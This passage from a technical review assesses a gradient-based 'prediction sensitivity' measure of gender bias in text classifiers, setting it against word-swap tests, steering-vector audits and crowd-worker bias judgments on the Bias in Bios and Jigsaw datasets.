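Another approach changes the model's internal representation of gender instead of changing a word in the input. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, look for a direction inside a language model that separates feminine from masculine text. They remove explicit gender from the input, set the model's internal state to a neutral point on that direction, and move it towards either end in 11 steps from −1 to 1. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the resulting outputs. The slope covers a wide range instead of one point, so for σ(10z) the same procedure would give about 0.67, compared with 0.0005 for the derivative at "she".

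In one task, language models judged whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. The researchers compared steering with two changes to the text: stating the applicant's gender, and adding a first name given almost exclusively to girls or to boys. Values are in percentage points, and negative values mean the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
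|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama-3.1, changing only the stated gender showed almost no bias, but changing names showed a substantial difference. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, these two text tests gave opposite results about which gender the model favoured. Steering showed bias in the same direction as changing names for all four models, though for Qwen2.5 it showed no more bias than the simplest test.

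The sizes in the last column are not strictly comparable with the others because the steering score is the change per unit. The full range from −1 to 1 is two units, so the implied difference between the ends is about twice the score. The result also depends on the texts used to find the direction. In a task about criminal verdicts, two datasets gave race scores of 19.66 and 4.62 for the same legal model, Saul-7B. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the scores differed because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales.

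This method is related to P but doesn't test it. It still supports the argument for looking beyond a list of explicit words. It also shares a weakness with the protected status model. The researchers took the gender direction from sentences full of stereotypes, so that direction may reflect associations that no causal account of gender would include.

### Comparing two models

Krishna and colleagues find P hard to interpret on its own and recommend using it only to compare models that share inputs and classes. Maughan and Near advise against even that. The disagreement matters because a developer who wants to release the fairer of two classifiers needs this comparison.

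P can make a classifier look fairer than another even though its output changes more when the pronoun is swapped. Suppose two classifiers with the same input and classes compute σ(10z) and σ(0.5z), again with z = 1 for "she" and −1 for "he". At "she", the slope is about 0.0005 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so P is about 260 times lower for the first. But swapping "she" for "he" changes the first classifier's output by almost 1 and the second's by only 0.24.

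The scale of the embeddings causes a separate problem. For example, one model's embedding values could be twice as large as another's, with the weights in its next layer half as large to compensate. The two models would give identical outputs for every text, but the first model's slopes, and therefore its P4, would be half as large. Using the same fixed embeddings for both models prevents this, which may be what Krishna and colleagues mean by a shared input space. Models that adjust their embeddings during training do not meet that condition. Multiplying the weights by the embedding values, as in P5, would cancel the difference in scale if the weights were not normalised again afterwards.

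Wang and colleagues tested whether their attribution scores could be used to select the fairest model. The candidates were seven versions of each BERT-type model, one ordinary and six trained to reduce bias, and four prompts for each generative model. They ranked the candidates by average attribution on identity words in a validation set, then compared this ranking with one based on word-swap unfairness on separate test data. Some attribution methods did well in particular cases, such as the gradient norm for race and religion in BERT. None consistently matched the simple alternative of running the word swaps on the validation set, which ranked the generative models perfectly.

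They suggest that methods for reducing bias change a model's behaviour and therefore its attributions, so scores from different versions no longer mean the same thing. Embedding scale cannot explain the failures among the generative models, because all four candidates had the same weights and differed only in the prompt. Ranking four candidates is a coarse test, and a PSM-weighted score might do better. Still, these candidates had the same inputs and classes, which is when Krishna and colleagues recommend comparison. Their paper contains no experiment on choosing between real text classifiers.

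This evidence favors Maughan and Near's caution. A developer choosing between models would do better to run word swaps on the same set of texts for each model and also test for proxies. Sensitivity is more useful for ranking one model's predictions, so that people can examine those with the highest scores first. Maughan and colleagues propose a monitor of this kind, which flags any new prediction whose score is far above the model's average on test data.

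### Access and cost

Computing P requires derivatives, and therefore access to the model's internals, while anyone who can submit text to a classifier and see its probabilities can run a word swap. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that the need for internal access makes their method of little use to journalists and other outsiders investigating someone else's system. Steering has the same limitation.

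Those with access can usually compute the gradients in a manageable time. Wang and colleagues measured about 0.03 seconds per comment for gradients in BERT and 0.24 seconds in Qwen3-4B, where occlusion took 4.2 seconds. For a classifier with 28 occupations, P needs 28 such calculations, while a word swap needs only two ordinary predictions. P needs one for each occupation because standard software returns the derivatives of one output at a time, and P takes absolute values before it adds the classes together.

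Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to audit with prediction sensitivity. Wang and colleagues excluded these models because the predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning, not directly on the input text. If gender changes the reasoning a model writes, a derivative calculated with that reasoning held fixed will miss the effect. Models also usually generate text one discrete word at a time, so there is no ordinary derivative through the choice of words. An auditor can still swap the pronoun and rerun the whole model, preferably several times because the reasoning may differ between runs on the same input.

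## How well the measure agreed with human judgments of bias

Krishna and colleagues asked people whether individual predictions looked biased, then checked whether P was higher for the predictions people had called biased. They did this for two classifiers, one per dataset.

For Bias in Bios, the group trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, to assign each biography one of 28 occupations. They used 107,171 biographies for training and set aside 91,917 for testing. They trained the Jigsaw classifier on 1,443,900 comments to label each one toxic or non-toxic, counting a comment as toxic if its toxicity score in the dataset was above 0.5. Given a random toxic comment and a random non-toxic one, the classifier rates the toxic one higher 95.7% of the time.

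The paper says the Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but this appears to be a mistake. The paper links to a competition whose data came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, according to the website of Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring comments. An earlier Jigsaw competition used about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, which may explain the mix-up. The paper's dataset sizes also point to Civil Comments, since they exactly match the 1,804,874 training comments and test sets of 97,320 listed in TensorFlow's catalogue entry for *jigsaw unintended bias*.

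In this dataset, "gender" describes the people a comment discusses, not its writer, because the competition data are labeled with the identities each comment mentions. A label that must be either male or female suits a biography better than a comment that mentions both men and women.

### The annotators' task

The group selected 900 misclassified test items from each dataset because it expected to find more bias among errors. It recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only those with the site's "master" status. Workers earned at least $15 an hour at an average pace. They saw each text with its predicted label and marked the prediction as biased or unbiased. At least three workers judged each item, and the group used the majority judgment.

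For the biographies, the group defined bias as a case where "an occupation is incorrectly predicted based on the gender associated with the biography". One example it showed the workers was the label "computer scientist" for a man who "achieved a masters degree in nursing". The workers called about 55% of the Bias in Bios predictions and about 50% of the Jigsaw predictions biased.

The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.43 for Bias in Bios and 0.47 for Jigsaw. With labels split about evenly, these values imply that two workers gave the same answer for roughly 72% and 74% of items. If three people judged each item, about four items in ten had a 2-to-1 vote, and replacing one worker could have reversed the label. This disagreement limits how closely any score can match the labels.

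### The correlations

The group's main statistic is the point-biserial correlation, which relates a numerical score to a yes-or-no label:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s · √(pq).

M₁ is the average score of the items that people called biased, M₀ is the average score of the others, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p and q are the shares of items in the two groups. The researchers also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label and is zero if the two are unrelated.

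| Score | Bias in Bios: correlation | Mutual information | Jigsaw: correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (equal weights) | 0.206 | 0.013 | 0.117 | 0.007 |
| Word-swap test (CF) | 0.326 | 0.025 | 0.214 | 0.022 |
| P4 (word list) | 0.340 | 0.037 | 0.227 | 0.054 |
| P5 (word list and embeddings) | 0.363 | 0.098 | 0.295 | 0.061 |
| P2 (PSM) | 0.397 | 0.102 | 0.358 | 0.097 |
| P3 (PSM and embeddings) | 0.441 | 0.105 | 0.374 | 0.101 |

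P3's correlation of 0.441 with the labels means that it accounts for about 19% of their variance (0.441² ≈ 0.19), compared with about 11% for the word-swap test. On Jigsaw the figures are 14% and 5%.

If the scores of the biased and unbiased items in Bias in Bios follow bell curves of equal width, a random biased item would score higher than a random unbiased one about 76% of the time with P3, 69% with the word-swap test and 62% with P1. This makes P3 useful for deciding which predictions to examine first, but much too weak to determine whether a particular prediction was biased.

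The correlation could not have reached 1, because the label has two values and the score has many. Even if a score with a bell-shaped distribution ranked every biased item above every unbiased one, the correlation would be only about 0.80. The six scores rank in the same order in all four columns, with P3 first, so the ranking is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

### Which gains are significant

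According to the paper's abstract, the new measure correlates better with the annotations than the word-swap test does, and the difference is statistically significant. The group tested this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the correlations on many random resamples of the items, using a threshold of p < 0.05. An appendix marks P3's result on Jigsaw as a significant gain.

By a rough calculation, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03 with 900 items. If the errors in two correlations are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.04. P3's leads over the word-swap test, 0.115 and 0.160, are roughly three and four times that. P4's leads, 0.014 and 0.013, could easily be chance unless P4 and the word-swap test ranked the items almost identically. P5's leads fall between those of P3 and P4. P2 has a clear lead on Jigsaw and a borderline one on Bias in Bios.

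Krishna and colleagues report weaker significance on Jigsaw and attribute this to noisy gender labels, which made the PSM less accurate. However, P3's lead over the word-swap test is larger on Jigsaw than on Bias in Bios.

### Where the advantage comes from

P4 and the word-swap test both take their gendered words from Bolukbasi and colleagues, so comparing them comes closest to showing what the group gained by computing slopes instead of swapping words. P4's correlation with human judgments is about 0.01 higher. Replacing P4's word list with a PSM, which gives P2, raises the correlation by 0.057 on Bias in Bios and 0.131 on Jigsaw. Multiplying by the embedding values raises it by 0.016 to 0.068.

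Measured by mutual information, P4 is more clearly ahead of the word-swap test, particularly on Jigsaw (0.054 against 0.022). On Bias in Bios, P5, which uses no PSM, does almost as well as P3. However, these are small values to estimate from 900 items, and the paper does not explain how the group estimated them.

The word-swap test did not use a PSM. The group could have used one to choose which words to replace or delete, and then measured the change in the prediction. Without that comparison, the results show that looking beyond a word list helps, but not that derivatives are the best way to do so.

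The word-swap test would have been a harder baseline to beat if it had used swaps that people had approved. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, point out that simple replacement can turn "white house" into "black house", a change that has nothing to do with fairness. They used the language model GPT-3 and a separate rewriting system to turn comments about one group into comments about another. For more than 75% of the pairs, crowd workers agreed that a toxicity classifier should treat the two versions the same.

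P1 uses no information about gender, but its correlations of 0.206 and 0.117 are too large to be chance. People may have seen bias more often in borderline predictions, where all the slopes tend to be steep. Whatever the cause, some of P3's correlation may reflect how unstable a prediction is in general. The paper doesn't report how much of P3's correlation remains after controlling for P1 or for the classifier's confidence.

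### What the labels measure

The workers saw only a text and a label, so they could recognise an error that fitted a stereotype but could not tell whether the classifier had relied on gender. Suppose a classifier labels a woman dentist "nurse" only because it confuses medical occupations. The workers would probably call the prediction biased, while P would correctly be low, and this disagreement would count against P. If a classifier labelled a male dentist "architect" because it relied on "he", the workers might see an ordinary mistake, and a high P would count as a false alarm.

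The instructions may have made the task harder. Both unbiased biography examples in the paper have the correct occupation, but every item in the study was an error, so these examples did not help workers recognise an error that was not biased.

Testing only errors also means that the study provides no evidence about P on a normal mixture of right and wrong predictions. Krishna and colleagues needed the correct answers to choose the test items, but those answers are unknown when a system is in live use, which is where P seems most useful. A classifier may also correctly label a woman "nurse" for the wrong reason, such as the word "she". P could be high for this prediction, but the group's definition would not count the prediction as biased because the occupation is right.

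The study used only one classifier per dataset, so it can't show whether the agreement would hold for other kinds of model. The group acknowledged that treating gender as binary was a limitation and planned to test other attributes, such as race and nationality.

### How much depends on the protected status model

Much of the advantage comes from the PSM, so the group checked what happens when it is a poor fit or biased. Some datasets lack the gender labels needed to train a PSM, so the group first trained one on each dataset and used it on the other. With the Jigsaw PSM, P3's correlation on Bias in Bios fell from 0.441 to 0.365, about the same as P5's 0.363. With the Bias in Bios PSM, P3's correlation on Jigsaw fell from 0.374 to 0.238, clearly below P5's 0.295.

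Both results are still higher than the word-swap test's. The appendix marks 0.238 as a significant gain over 0.214, which is surprising for such a small difference. Mutual information again conflicts with the correlations, with the borrowed PSM scoring slightly worse than the word list on Bias in Bios (0.091 against 0.098) and better on Jigsaw (0.083 against 0.061).

In the second check, the group removed half of the female examples from the PSM's training data. The PSM's recall for women fell by about 18%, which would leave it recognising roughly 80% of them, while its accuracy for men stayed the same. P3's correlation on Bias in Bios dropped to 0.259, below the word-swap test's 0.326 and not far above P1's 0.206. A PSM can therefore seem reasonably accurate and still produce a worse score than swapping pronouns does. An auditor should check the PSM's accuracy separately for each gender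 before using it.

Krishna and colleagues advise anyone without a strong PSM to use a list of gendered words instead. This is sensible, but it gives up most of the measure's advantage over the word-swap test. P4, which uses the word list, correlates with human judgments only slightly better than that test does, while P5, which uses a PSM, leads the test by 0.037 on Bias in Bios and 0.081 on Jigsaw.

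They also reply to the objection that the score depends on the choice of weights. They argue that other measures depend on similar choices, since a classifier-based measure needs a threshold and a word-swap test needs a word list. That is true, but on Bias in Bios the choice of weights moves the correlation from 0.206 to 0.441, a difference about twice as large as P3's lead over the word-swap test.

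### Later studies of people's judgments

In a small study, Wang and colleagues instead treated the change under a word swap as the truth and tested whether people could detect it with the help of explanations that highlight the words behind a prediction. They chose 48 comments related to race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. Six annotators first judged the toxicity of each comment, then looked at several explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each was to interpret and how far the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how well their bias ratings correlated with the actual change under a swap.

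| Explanation | Correlation with change under a swap | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words. Input × gradient multiplies slopes by embedding values, much as P5 does. The L2 version of input × gradient was the easiest to interpret but hardly helped people find bias. The same scores did much better when Wang and colleagues compared them directly with the effects of race swaps instead of showing them to people, with correlations of 0.49 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B. An auditor may therefore do better to sort predictions by a gradient score than to ask people for their impressions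 of highlighted words.

With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.433 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Still, even when people saw explanations, their ratings only partly matched the word-swap results. The workers in the 2022 study saw no explanations.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained occupation classifiers on biographies in which people had marked the words that justified the label. The classifiers whose explanations best matched those words were not consistently fairer.

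The moderate agreement among the 2022 annotators is also typical of more recent work on language models. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human raters struggled to score individual items consistently for bias, although their scores generally rose with those of an automatic judge. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests for social bias in longer conversations, reports moderate consistency both among annotators and between their majority vote and a language model judge. In a study like that of Krishna and colleagues, more annotators per item would reduce the noise, and reporting the share who saw bias would keep information that a majority vote discards.

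More annotators would not help if they lacked the facts they needed. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for predicting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when they learned that a separate model for each group would be equally accurate, or had no information about those models' accuracy. When the separate models' accuracies differed, participants tended to see a system that kept the difference as fairer, especially if one group had supplied more training data. The researchers recruited partly through a computer science department and data science groups, so other people might respond differently.

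Explaining a fairness measure doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a tool for assessing fairness. Both groups could use it to identify biases, but they misjudged how well they understood the measures. A future test of P could show annotators how the prediction changes when the pronoun does, and check that they understand this before asking whether the prediction is biased.
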